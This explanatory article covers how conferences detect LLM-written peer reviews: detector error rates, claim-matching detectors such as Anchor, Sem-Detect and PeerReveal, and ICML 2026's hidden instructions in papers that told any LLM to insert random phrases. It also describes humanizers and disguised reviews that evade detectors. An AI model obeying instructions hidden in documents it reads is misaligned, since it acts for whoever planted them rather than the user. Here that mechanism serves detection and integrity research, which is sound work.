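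Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on three categories of text (human, AI-edited and AI-generated). It classified 90.2% of the texts correctly, and its average F1 across the categories was 90.4. The average F1 fell to 86.6 on emails and 85.0 on text from one LLM, both of which were absent from the training data. The training data they describe also contain no reviews of scientific papers, so a separate check on real ICLR reviews was important.

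### False alarms and misses

Pangram ran that check on reviews from ICLR 2022, which were written before ChatGPT came out, so almost any flag on them must be a mistake. There were over 10,000 of these reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*. EditLens classed none of them as fully AI-generated and 12 as edited by AI. With no errors in 10,000 reviews, the true false positive rate for the "fully AI-generated" label is probably below 0.03%, at least for people who write as reviewers did in 2022. Some reviewers may since have picked up habits of phrasing from chatbots, which reviews from 2022 can't show.

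Independent tests also find few false alarms on text written without LLM help. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Jabarian and Imas (2025) seem to have done the fullest comparison of detectors. According to the summary in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), they found that Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

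Pangram misses AI text far more often than it wrongly flags human text. In the test on abstracts, it labelled between 26.5% (social sciences) and 45.2% (health sciences) of the AI-rewritten ones as fully human. The rate also varied strongly with the LLM version. A rewritten abstract keeps a person's content, so a review written entirely by an LLM should be easier to catch. But reviewers can use a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to get past detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors recognised fewer than 4% of AI rewrites once a humanizer had reworded them.

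For ICLR, the more worrying error is classifying a review as fully AI-generated when an LLM only polished the reviewer's own opinion. The evidence on this conflicts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts after light AI refinement. The organisers of NeurIPS's position paper track (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit ten 100-word passages in ways their rules allowed, and Pangram flagged none of them. The first test used a flagging threshold of 0.50, while the NeurIPS organisers describe one of 0.75. Ten passages is also a very small sample, and neither test used peer reviews.

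The false positive rate also depends on which labels are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but Pangram's false positives rose sharply when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels. Pangram's 21% figure is therefore more reliable than its claim that more than half of the reviews involved AI.

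Short texts can also produce unstable results. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer (2026), who says he never uses AI, recounts that Pangram flagged a passage of about 300 words from his 5,000-word essay as entirely AI-written but cleared the essay as a whole. This is one person's experience, but reviews are much closer in length to the passage than to the essay. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that the reviews Pangram classed as fully AI-generated averaged 507 words and the rest 424.

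Baumann and colleagues also checked the labels against complaints. They searched 159,775 author comments on ICLR 2026 papers and found 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated. Pangram had classed 50 of these as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. Authors offered only vague suspicions about the eight reviews not classed as fully AI-generated, but often cited evidence, such as invented references, for the other 50. One reviewer had admitted using ChatGPT.

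This agreement is encouraging, but the complaints may not be fully independent evidence, because authors could look up Pangram's published labels or run a detector themselves before complaining. The agreement is also little evidence about AI reviews that no author noticed.

### Other estimates of how common AI reviews are

Shen and Wang (2026) found a similar figure with their own detector in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*. They trained it on human reviews from 2021 and on imitations written by the LLM DeepSeek Reasoner, then ran it on reviews of about 500 ICLR papers per year and on smaller samples from the journal *Nature Communications*.

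| Year | ICLR reviews classed as AI-generated | *Nature Communications* reviews classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% of 1,937 | 0% of 348 |
| 2023 | 0% of 1,887 | 0.3% of 287 |
| 2024 | 7.3% of 1,818 | 1.7% of 460 |
| 2025 | 20.0% of 1,961 | 12.3% of 406 |

The journal samples are small. Sampling error alone means that the 2025 share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 16%.

For ICLR, the years seem to refer to the conference, not to when people wrote the reviews. Reviewers for ICLR 2023 finished their first reviews shortly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which fits the zero for that year. The 20% for 2025 would then describe reviews from late 2024, a year before the ones Pangram screened. The two estimates are close, so the share of AI-generated reviews may have hardly grown between the two conferences, or the detectors may differ in how much they miss.

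Shen and Wang's near-zero results for the early years are good evidence that their detector seldom flags human reviews. Its ability to catch AI reviews is less certain, because all of its training examples came from one LLM and one prompt. It also has only two categories, so it must classify a polished human review as either human or AI-generated.

The estimate depends heavily on the boundary between polishing and writing. Duarte and colleagues ran both EditLens and their own detector, Sem-Detect, on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. EditLens classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as refined by an LLM, while Sem-Detect classed 5% as AI-generated and 61% as refined. The totals for any AI involvement, 56% and 66%, are fairly close, so the results differ mainly in how much the LLM did. Duarte and colleagues don't claim that either detector is right, since nobody knows how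 these reviewers worked.

LLM wording was therefore common in ICLR 2026 reviews. The share written entirely by an LLM could be well below 21% if Sem-Detect correctly separates those reviews from ones an LLM only edited, or above 21% if EditLens missed many of them.

### A gap of 0.3 points

Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Plagiarism Today puts the averages at roughly 4.1 for fully human reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones. With this many reviews, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with how much individual scores vary.

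Neither source gives the standard deviation, which describes the typical distance of a score from the average. If it is 2 points in both groups and the scores follow a bell curve, the gap is 0.15 standard deviations. The AUROC is then

AUROC = Φ(0.3 / (2 × √2)) = Φ(0.106) ≈ 0.54

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A random AI review would have the higher score in 54% of comparisons with a random human one, barely better than a coin toss. The ICLR 2025 ratings that Liu and colleagues collected had a smaller standard deviation of about 1.2, which would raise the AUROC to 0.57.

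If 21% of reviews are AI-generated, seeing a score of 8 raises the chance that a review is AI-generated only to about 26%. This assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 2 and that reviews that aren't AI-generated are all scored like the fully human ones. ICLR reviewers wrote about four reviews each on average, and averaging four independent scores from the same reviewer raises the AUROC only from 0.54 to 0.58.

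Emi interprets the gap as a sign that reviewers let AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. He argues that if they had used AI only to express their own opinions, AI and human reviews would have the same average score. That holds only if the two groups of reviewers are equally strict and review similar papers, and there are reasons to doubt both.

Reviewers who are busy, inexperienced or new to a subject may be more likely to use an LLM, and they may be more lenient whether or not they use one. LLM use may be more common in some research areas, and average scores can differ between areas. Emi found that papers with more AI-generated text got lower scores, so the gap would also change if those papers received a disproportionate share of AI reviews. Comparing AI and human reviews of the same paper would remove the differences between papers, but not between reviewers.

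A randomised experiment can deal with both problems. ICML randomly assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to a policy that banned LLMs or one that allowed limited help. Kim and colleagues found that the policy had almost no effect on scores, which suggests that letting reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish a review doesn't make them noticeably more generous. But 22.5% of the survey respondents under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway, which would have hidden part of any effect. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when an LLM writes the whole review.

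If the reviewers had copied an LLM's score, the gap would probably have been much larger. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The models' average scores were 7.3 and 6.1, which are 3.0 and 1.8 points above the human reviewers' average of 4.3. With differences that large, a gap of 0.3 would appear if only between a tenth and a sixth of the fully AI-generated reviews carried the LLM's own score and the rest had scores like those people give. This is a rough calculation from a small sample, and reviewers who asked for a critical review may have got lower scores from their chatbots. Still, it suggests that many reviewers who let an LLM write the text may have chosen the score themselves.

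Earlier findings on the direction of the gap also conflict. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Russo Latona and colleagues that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. According to the commentary *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, earlier community analyses found AI reviews harsher than human ones.

Scores from AI-labelled reviews seem to carry less information. Baumann and colleagues took 8,015 papers that had at least one fully AI-generated review and at least one other review, and tested how well the average score from each kind predicted acceptance. The AUROC was 0.71 for the AI reviews and 0.82 for the others. The gap is partly because many papers had only one AI review, and a single score is noisier than an average of several. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.80.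 Acceptance is also an imperfect test, because the people deciding had read these reviews and may have given less weight to ones that looked AI-generated.

### How many flags are right

The table below shows how the base rate affects flags at a conference with 10,000 reviews if the detector catches 85% of AI-generated reviews.

| AI-generated reviews | False positive rate | AI reviews flagged | Other reviews flagged | Share of flags that are right |
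|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 15% | 1,700 | 1,200 | 59% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 0.1% | 1,700 | 8 | 99.5% |
| 100 (1%) | 15% | 85 | 1,485 | 5% |
| 100 (1%) | 0.1% | 85 | 10 | 90% |

With a false positive rate of 15%, a flag is a weak reason to accuse anyone even where AI reviews are common, and almost worthless where they are rare. Pangram's false positive rate on human text that AI hasn't edited is closer to 0.1% or lower. If every ICLR review were either written without AI or fully AI-generated, nearly all of the 15,899 flags would be right. The 21% of reviews flagged would also be an underestimate, because a detector that catches 85% of AI reviews would flag 21% of all reviews if about 25% were AI-generated.

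Many reviews fall between these two extremes, though, and the error rate for polished reviews is probably higher. Suppose that 3,000 of the 8,000 other reviews in the second row were human opinions polished by an LLM, and that the detector classed 10% of them as fully AI-generated. (Both numbers are invented.) It would then wrongly flag 300 polished reviews and five untouched ones, and the share of correct flags would drop from 99.5% to 85%. A control sample from 2022 can't measure this error, because nobody was polishing reviews with ChatGPT at the time. Researchers would need reviews with a known history, such as drafts that volunteers wrote and then had an LLM edit.

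### What ICLR's organisers did

The day after Emi's report, ICLR announced in *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* that it would use detectors only to decide which reviews needed a closer look. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, and the senior area chairs above them would then identify the bad reviews. ICLR asked authors to send confidential complaints with evidence of false claims or invented references, and warned that reviewers responsible for such reviews could have their own papers rejected.

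This standard protects reviewers who used an LLM only to polish their English, and it bases the penalty on a fault in the review that a person can check. One widely shared review, for example, complained about "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the LLM had failed to read the figures. But an AI review that makes only vague, plausible comments contains no such fault for an author to report. Plagiarism Today adds that authors have little reason to complain about a generous AI review.

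According to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (March 2026), the organisers then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had classed as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs were to treat this as one sign of low quality, much like excessive shortness. ICLR said it would remove reviewers who were repeatedly flagged for low quality from its pool for future conferences. The retrospective doesn't say how many reviews were flagged or how many reviewers were removed, and it doesn't mention rejecting anyone's paper because of a bad review.

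Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but lets more AI reviews through. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a test of GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero classed 108 of them as human, so requiring both detectors to agree would have dropped more than a fifth of Pangram's flags. Some of the 108 were presumably false alarms by Pangram, and others AI-generated articles that GPTZero missed.

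A security breach made the area chairs' work harder. During the discussion period, someone scraped and released the identities of many reviewers and authors. Some reviewers then came under pressure to change their scores. ICLR restored all scores to their pre-discussion values and assigned new area chairs to every paper. The new chairs had to judge unfamiliar reviews and work out how the interrupted discussions would probably have ended.

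Other organisers have been stricter. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 over reviewers' LLM use. The NeurIPS position paper track, which required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, rejected 77 papers because Pangram classed at least 90% of their text as AI-generated. For another 123 papers, it let authors appeal by showing earlier versions of their work. NeurIPS could ask for this because authors often have a version history, whereas a reviewer who types comments straight into a form may have no drafts.

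The number of reviews is also growing. Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, compared with 19,525 valid submissions the year before. At the 2026 average of 3.9 reviews per paper, that would mean about 234,000 reviews. If none of them involved an LLM, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would still flag about 234.

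## Comparing a review's claims with those an LLM would make

ICLR's detectors could show organisers that an LLM had probably worded a review, but not whether the opinions in it were the reviewer's own. Other detectors test this by having one or more LLMs review the same paper and measuring how closely the suspect review's points match theirs. If a reviewer lists their own criticisms and has an LLM fix the English, many of those criticisms should still differ from the ones an LLM would raise. A review that an LLM wrote from scratch should make similar points to other LLM reviews of the paper, even after someone changes the wording.

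Yu and colleagues proposed this comparison in October 2024 and developed it into a detector called Anchor, which compares whole reviews. Sem-Detect, released by Duarte and colleagues in May 2026, compares individual claims. PeerReveal followed in November 2026 and learns from the claims directly. It is the most accurate of the three, but its tests suggest that matching points with other reviews of the same paper contributes little.

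### Anchor: one comparison per review

Anchor gives the paper to an LLM with a short, general prompt and gets back a reference review. An embedding model converts the reference review and the suspect review into lists of numbers, a and b, that represent their meaning. Anchor then calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists, treated as arrows, point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. Anchor flags the review if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Because organisers don't know which chatbot a reviewer used, they can repeat the comparison with references from several LLMs and flag the review if its similarity to any of them exceeds the threshold.

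Yu and colleagues built a dataset of 788,984 reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers to compare Anchor with 18 existing open-source text detectors. Their detailed counts show that half of the reviews, about 394,500, came from LLMs and the rest from humans, although they describe all of them as AI-written in the abstract. They set each detector's threshold using human reviews from before ChatGPT.

With a target false positive rate of 0.1%, Anchor caught 63.5% of the reviews by GPT-4o, 59.7% of those by Gemini 1.5 Pro and 59.6% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing detector, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. It caught 17.1%, 61.5% and 43.5% respectively. None of the other 17 detectors caught more than 2.3% of any model's reviews. Having the paper therefore helped much more with GPT-4o than with Claude, but didn't help with Gemini.

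An outside test gives better evidence that Anchor responds to ideas. In *PeerPrism*, Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had six LLMs rework 674 human reviews in several ways. They also had the LLMs review the same papers independently.

| Origin of the review | Share flagged by Anchor |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0.9% |
| An LLM reworded a person's review | 1.2% |
| An LLM wrote up the main points of a person's review | 3.7% |
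| An LLM expanded a person's review, using the paper | 18.1% |
| An LLM merged a person's review with four LLM reviews | 41.2% |
| An LLM wrote it alone | 88.9% |

An LLM wrote the wording of the reviews in every row except the first, but the share flagged rises only as the LLM contributes more of the criticism. Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on wording, flagged 90.7% of the reviews that an LLM had written from a person's points.

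The human reviews from 2023 and 2024 in this test may already contain some LLM text. More importantly, Anchor can flag human reviews that an LLM has heavily edited. In Yu and colleagues' own test, again with a target false positive rate of 0.1%, it flagged at most 1.9% of human reviews after minimal, moderate or extensive LLM editing, but 60.8% at the heaviest level. More editing also made the reviews less similar in meaning to the originals. At the heaviest level, the LLM had probably changed some of the criticism along with the English, so not all of these flags are clearly wrong.

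### Following one review through Sem-Detect

A single comparison covers everything in a review at once, including the summary of the paper, which will be similar whoever writes it. Sem-Detect instead has an LLM split the review into claims. It keeps the judgments, suggestions and questions, and discards descriptions of the paper and general remarks, such as whether the paper suits the conference.

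Suppose a reviewer gives a 4 to a paper that predicts maize yields from satellite images. (The review and all its similarities are invented.) The reviewer complains that the authors never compare their model with using last year's yield as the prediction, and that all the farms are in Iowa. They also notice that the cloud-removal step uses images taken after the harvest, which would reveal the yield, and they ask how the model performed in the 2012 drought.

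Sem-Detect compares these four claims with three LLM reviews of the paper. For claim i and reference review j, it finds the most similar claim c:

s(i, j) = max cos(claim i, c), over all claims c in review j

It then keeps the highest of the three results for each claim.

| Reviewer's claim | LLM review 1 | LLM review 2 | LLM review 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with last year's yield | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
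| All the farms are in Iowa | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Some images are from after the harvest | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| How did the model do in the 2012 drought? | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The LLMs' comments also included requests for a simpler comparison and more varied farms, but none were about the late images or the drought. The best matches average 0.66. In Duarte and colleagues' test data, the median of this average was about 0.73 for AI-generated reviews and 0.64 for both human-written and AI-rewritten ones, so the invented review looks more like a person's. If the reviewer uses a chatbot to polish the review, the sentence about the images may become "the preprocessing pipeline raises concerns about temporal leakage", but its best match should stay low because the point is the same.

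The average is one of five measurements based on claims. Sem-Detect adds four based on wording, such as how predictable the text is to a language model. A set of decision trees combines all nine. The claim measurements mainly separate AI-generated reviews from the other two categories, while the wording measurements help separate untouched human reviews from rewritten ones.

Duarte and colleagues evaluated Sem-Detect using macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three categories. It scored about 0.59 with claims alone, 0.76 with wording alone and 0.84 with both.

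### Separating rewritten reviews from generated ones

When the test included only human and fully AI-generated reviews, Sem-Detect caught 76.0% of the AI-generated ones at a false positive rate of 0.1%. EditLens, the model behind Pangram's count, caught 60.6%. The 25.5% improvement in Duarte and colleagues' abstract is this gain of 15.4 percentage points expressed relative to EditLens's rate.

That lead is uncertain because the test set had only about 600 human reviews. A false positive rate of 0.1% therefore allowed no false positives, so one unusual human review could change the result considerably. The researchers resampled the data and estimated the uncertainty at 11 points for Sem-Detect and 16 for EditLens. At a false positive rate of 1%, the two detectors were almost level, at 97.3% and 95.6%.

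Sem-Detect's more useful result is that it rarely mistakes polished reviews for AI-generated ones. It labelled fewer than 3.5% of AI-rewritten reviews and 0.66% of untouched human reviews as AI-generated. However, it labelled 35% of the untouched human reviews as AI-rewritten. A venue that allows polishing can ignore that error, but under a complete ban on LLMs it would be a false accusation.

Sem-Detect was also less sensitive to unfamiliar LLMs, catching 67% of AI-generated reviews from three models it wasn't trained on, compared with 91% from the models it was trained on. It tended to label the reviews it missed as AI-rewritten. Training it on two more model families raised the share it caught, but more of its flags were wrong.

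The researchers also checked whether false statements about a paper could reveal that an LLM wrote the review, since ICLR had asked authors to report reviews containing them. In reviews of 30 papers, people made an average of 0.32 clearly false statements per review, while the LLMs averaged between 0.03 and 0.17. The sample is small and an LLM did the checking, but the result suggests that punishing false statements may catch careless human reviewers more often than LLMs.

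### PeerReveal: learning from individual claims

Sem-Detect summarises the matches in a predetermined way. *PeerReveal* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) instead learns which claims and relationships matter. It is a small transformer, the type of neural network on which LLMs are built. Its inputs are every judgment, suggestion and question from the suspect review and from three LLM reviews of the same paper, plus the four wording measurements that Sem-Detect uses.

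The network compares each claim in the suspect review with the reference claims and gives more weight to the relationships that were informative in training. For the maize review, it could learn that a shared request for a simpler comparison is weak evidence of an LLM because people often make one too, while an unmatched point about late images is stronger evidence of a person. Nobody has shown that the network does this, but an average of 0.66 would not distinguish between the two kinds of evidence.

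PeerReveal then produces two probabilities: a, that the review is fully AI-generated, and b, that it is AI-rewritten if it isn't fully AI-generated. The three final probabilities are:

- P(AI-generated) = a
- P(AI-rewritten) = (1 − a) × b
- P(human) = (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If a is 0.05 and b is 0.20 for the maize review, it has a 5% probability of being AI-generated, 19% of being AI-rewritten and 76% of being human.

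At the prices Li, Duarte and Li give, checking all 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews with this method would cost less than $4,000 in LLM calls, even if every review needed its own three references.

### Reviews made in unfamiliar ways

PeerReveal was trained on the same standard machine learning reviews as Sem-Detect. It reached a macro-F1 of 96.0% on new reviews from LLMs and prompts represented in its training data, and 88.0% when both the LLMs and the prompts were new. Li, Duarte and Li then built a harder test, PeerShift, with 5,430 reviews of papers in machine learning, the natural sciences (from *Nature Communications*), and psychology and social science (from *PeerJ*). A third of the reviews are human-written, a third AI-rewritten and a third AI-generated. The LLMs, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced the reviews in ways absent from the detector's training data.

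| Detector and training data | Machine learning | *Nature Communications* | *PeerJ* | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeerReveal, standard machine learning reviews only | 48.1% | | | |
| PeerReveal, standard reviews from all three fields | 58.7% | 73.9% | 77.7% | 70.5% |
| PeerReveal, with difficult examples added | 80.0% | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Sem-Detect, standard reviews from all three fields | 39.8% | 55.1% | 58.3% | 51.5% |
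| Sem-Detect, with difficult examples added | 51.5% | 55.6% | 60.2% | 56.2% |

The 48.1% is a poor result for a detector that had reached 96.0% on familiar reviews, since guessing among three equally common categories would give about 33%. That version recognised 92% of the human reviews but only 30% of the AI-generated ones.

Adding difficult examples raised PeerReveal's overall score by almost 12 points. Adding the same amount of ordinary AI text from the same base model raised it by only about one point, so the difficulty of the examples mattered much more than their number. However, Li, Duarte and Li used some reviews made in the same ways as the test reviews to choose which version of the trained detector to keep. Without those reviews, the score fell by about 1.4 points.

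The reference reviews matter less than the method's design suggests. When the researchers replaced them with LLM reviews of a different paper, macro-F1 fell only from 81.5% to 79.9%, averaged over five training runs. In a separate comparison, removing the references altogether lowered it by 3.7 points. PeerReveal must therefore rely mostly on the kind of claims a review makes, rather than on whether an LLM made the same claims about that paper. For example, the AI-generated reviews in PeerShift contain 18 judgments on average, compared with seven in the human ones.

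PeerReveal correctly identified 91% of the AI-generated reviews. It wrongly labeled 1.7% of the human reviews and 8.4% of the AI-rewritten ones as AI-generated. Suppose a conference has 10,000 reviews, of which 2,000 are AI-generated, 3,000 AI-rewritten and 5,000 human. At these rates, PeerReveal would flag 1,828 reviews correctly and 338 wrongly, so 84% of its flags would be right. If only 500 reviews were AI-generated, with 3,000 still AI-rewritten and 6,500 human, that share would drop to 56%.

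PeerReveal was not the best detector under the stricter standard of evidence an organiser might require before flagging anyone. When at most 1% of the human and rewritten reviews could be flagged, it caught 60.8% of the AI-generated ones. A version of RoBERTa trained on the same difficult examples caught 72.8%, using only the text of the suspect review.

EditLens did much worse on this task. Its AUROC was 0.98 when the test contained only human and AI-generated reviews, but 0.73 when the test also included rewritten reviews, counted as not AI-generated. Even a detector that uses claims can confuse AI-generated reviews with AI-rewritten ones. On the dataset that Saha and colleagues built, PeerReveal recognised only 48% of the AI-generated reviews and labelled about half of them AI-rewritten.

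PeerShift is deliberately hard, and PeerReveal seems to do better on reviews that nobody has tried to disguise. It flagged all 35 reviews from two public AI reviewing services, although that is a small sample. It did much worse on another set of reviews that the researchers made to escape detection. PeerReveal missed 72% of these disguised reviews when its threshold was set to flag 1% of human reviews, and 49% when it was set to flag 5%. The disguised reviews had also passed an automated quality check, so poor writing would not necessarily reveal them.

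A detector's high score on known types of AI review therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will handle someone determined to evade it. Most reviewers who use a chatbot to save time won't work to evade detection, but one person could build a tool that does it for many others. Li, Duarte and Li accept that any fixed detector can be evaded and propose retraining the detector repeatedly on new difficult examples. They completed only one round, so it is unclear whether repeated retraining would make the detector harder to evade.

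### The rating as a given

PeerReveal matches its reference reviews to the suspect review's rating where possible. If a reviewer gives a paper a 4, PeerReveal asks the LLMs to write reviews that justify a 4. Sem-Detect does the same. Without this step, a harsh human review might differ from the references because LLMs tend to be more generous, and the detector could mistake that difference in severity for evidence of who wrote the review.

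The rating itself therefore provides no evidence about who chose it. An organiser who wanted to use the rating as evidence would also need a score-based detector such as J-Detector. The AI-generated reviews in both sets of tests also had ratings taken from human reviews, so the tests measure how well a detector recognises a review an LLM wrote to justify a given rating, not whether the LLM would have chosen that rating.

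A claim-based detector can correctly flag a review whose reasons came from an LLM, even though a person chose the score. It will probably also miss a review whose score was copied from a chatbot if the reviewer wrote their own criticisms.

### When a careful person makes an LLM's points

People and LLMs often notice the same problems. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4's reviews were about as similar in meaning to human reviews as human reviews were to one another. If a paper leaves out an obvious comparison, a careful reviewer and a competent LLM should both point it out.

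A few shared points raise a long review's average best match only a little, because the other points dilute them. But if the maize reviewer had stopped after the first two points, the average would have been 0.84, well above what is typical of AI-generated reviews, even though both criticisms were correct and the reviewer's own. The wording would offer some protection, but having an LLM polish the English would remove much of it. People who write in a second language may be especially at risk, since they have more reason to use an LLM this way.

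Li, Duarte and Li give an example from ICLR 2022 in which a human reviewer criticised a paper for combining known techniques and for a weak result in one table. The review had a similarity of 0.895 with GPT-5.5's review of the same paper, above Anchor's threshold of 0.873, so Anchor flagged it. A review by another LLM, Grok 4.3, scored 0.798 and passed. PeerReveal classified both reviews correctly, but one example can't show how often it would avoid wrongly flagging a reviewer like this one.

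PeerReveal's false positive rate of 1.7% is also an average. It could be much higher for people who write short, conventional reviews, just as a score-based detector may repeatedly flag lenient reviewers. Researchers could check this by taking the pre-ChatGPT reviews that share the most points with LLM reviews and measuring how many the detector flags before and after polishing.

Newer LLMs could increase the overlap. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes human ideas are distinctive, and that future models may produce insights as original as an expert's. They ask whether the origin of an idea would still matter if the idea were good. It may not matter to an author trying to improve a paper, but a conference that asks for three independent opinions doesn't get them if two come from the same chatbot.

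A reviewer may also read an LLM's review, check each point against the paper and keep the ones they agree with. Li, Duarte and Li approximated such mixtures by replacing some claims in AI-rewritten human reviews with claims from AI-generated reviews. PeerReveal labelled 31% of the reviews AI-generated when half the claims came from the LLM, and 48% when three quarters did. It could not detect whether a person had checked the borrowed claims, because a claim can read exactly the same whether or not someone has checked it.

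## ICML 2026: hidden instructions that mark LLM reviews

Detectors that compare claims can wrongly flag a reviewer who happens to make the same points as an LLM. The organisers of ICML 2026 reduced this risk by hiding an instruction in each paper that told any LLM to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. They found both phrases in 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use LLMs, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

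### Two policies

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Before setting the rules for 2026, the organisers surveyed past reviewers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Of the 74 people who answered the main question, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred to have some LLM help. The sample was small, but it suggested that any single rule would alienate many reviewers, so the organisers adopted two rules.

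One ICML 2026 policy banned reviewers from using LLMs, except inadvertently through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use LLMs that met certain privacy conditions for help with understanding a paper and polishing a review. Reviewers could not ask the LLM for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, or a draft. ICML recommended that they form their overall judgment without the LLM and return to it only to polish the text.

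Authors could require the ban for their own paper, and 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers had this requirement. Any reviewer who was an author of such a paper had to be willing to follow the ban too. Kim and colleagues report that 16.2% of the reviewers ICML asked preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% would accept either. ICML gave each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy was assigned the ban, according to Agarwal and colleagues, although 486 reviewers who joined late had to follow it. Altogether, the ban applied to 63% of reviewers.

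The organisers enforced the ban using planted phrases rather than a general text detector. A general detector was also no use under the permissive policy, because that policy allowed polishing with an LLM.

### Drawing the phrases at random

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). For ICML, the organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper's hidden instructions. For example, one paper's phrases might be "a careful balance of scope" and "the surrounding empirical record" (both invented). A reviewer who gives the file to a chatbot and asks for a review will probably get one that contains both phrases, and they will appear in the submitted review if the reviewer pastes it into the form.

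The dictionary contains 170,000 × 169,999 / 2 different pairs, or about 14.4 billion. A review written without an LLM may still contain several dictionary phrases by chance. If it contains m of them, they form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the probability that the paper's own pair is among them is

P(false flag) = [m(m − 1)/2] / 14.4 billion

With eight dictionary phrases there are 28 pairs, so the probability is about 1 in 500 million.

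This calculation requires no assumption about how people write. A style-based detector can repeatedly flag the same person by mistake, and Rao and colleagues choose phrases at random partly to avoid this. The organisers choose the phrases without regard to the reviewer or the paper, so using a favourite expression in every review does not make a reviewer more likely to match the phrases drawn for the next paper.

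The family-wise error rate is the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole set. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the events are related. Adding up the reviews therefore gives an upper limit:

Family-wise error rate ≤ Σ [mᵢ(mᵢ − 1)/2] / 14.4 billion

Here mᵢ is the number of dictionary phrases in review i. If each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight, the limit would be 53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion, or about 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues report the same figure for ICML. (The eight is an assumption that makes the example match.)

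Rao and colleagues' main statistical contribution is to add up each review's actual chance of matching the mark by coincidence, instead of giving every review an equal share of the permitted error. They tested this on 10,022 ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT, using as the mark a single invented citation drawn from 109,989 combinations of surname and year. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally, so a family-wise error rate of 1% would allow each review a chance of about one in a million. A review that contains just one of the possible citations has a 1 in 109,989 chance of matching, which is already above that limit, so the correction would not allow any flags.

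Most of these reviews contained none of the possible citations, and all of them together contained only about 320. This puts the family-wise error rate at 320 / 109,989, or 0.3%, at most, which is low enough for the organisers to test every review. If the total were too high, they would first exclude the reviews and phrases responsible for most of the coincidences. They must do this before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper, since otherwise they could choose the exclusions to suit the result.

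Rao and colleagues mixed 100 marked LLM reviews into the set. With the family-wise error rate limited to 1%, the test detected all 100 with no false positives. At 0.1%, it detected 92.

A small dictionary works much less well. When the researchers drew the mark from 1,000 rare technical terms, almost every human review contained at least one of them, and the average review contained 4.6. To limit the family-wise error rate to 5%, the researchers had to exclude so many terms and reviews that the test detected only 4% of the marked reviews. ICML's larger dictionary and second phrase made coincidences far rarer, but the test worked only if the LLM included both phrases.

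### The flagged reviews

A person checked every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it in the review. The 795 confirmed reviews came from 506 reviewers and made up about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. ICML deleted all 795. It also deleted the remaining reviews by the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, and removed those reviewers from the reviewer pool.

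Each submission had to name one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer", and ICML rejected the submission if that person had written a flagged review. ICML rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of all submissions, because of reviews by 398 of the 506 flagged reviewers. The other 108 were not the reciprocal reviewer for any active submission.

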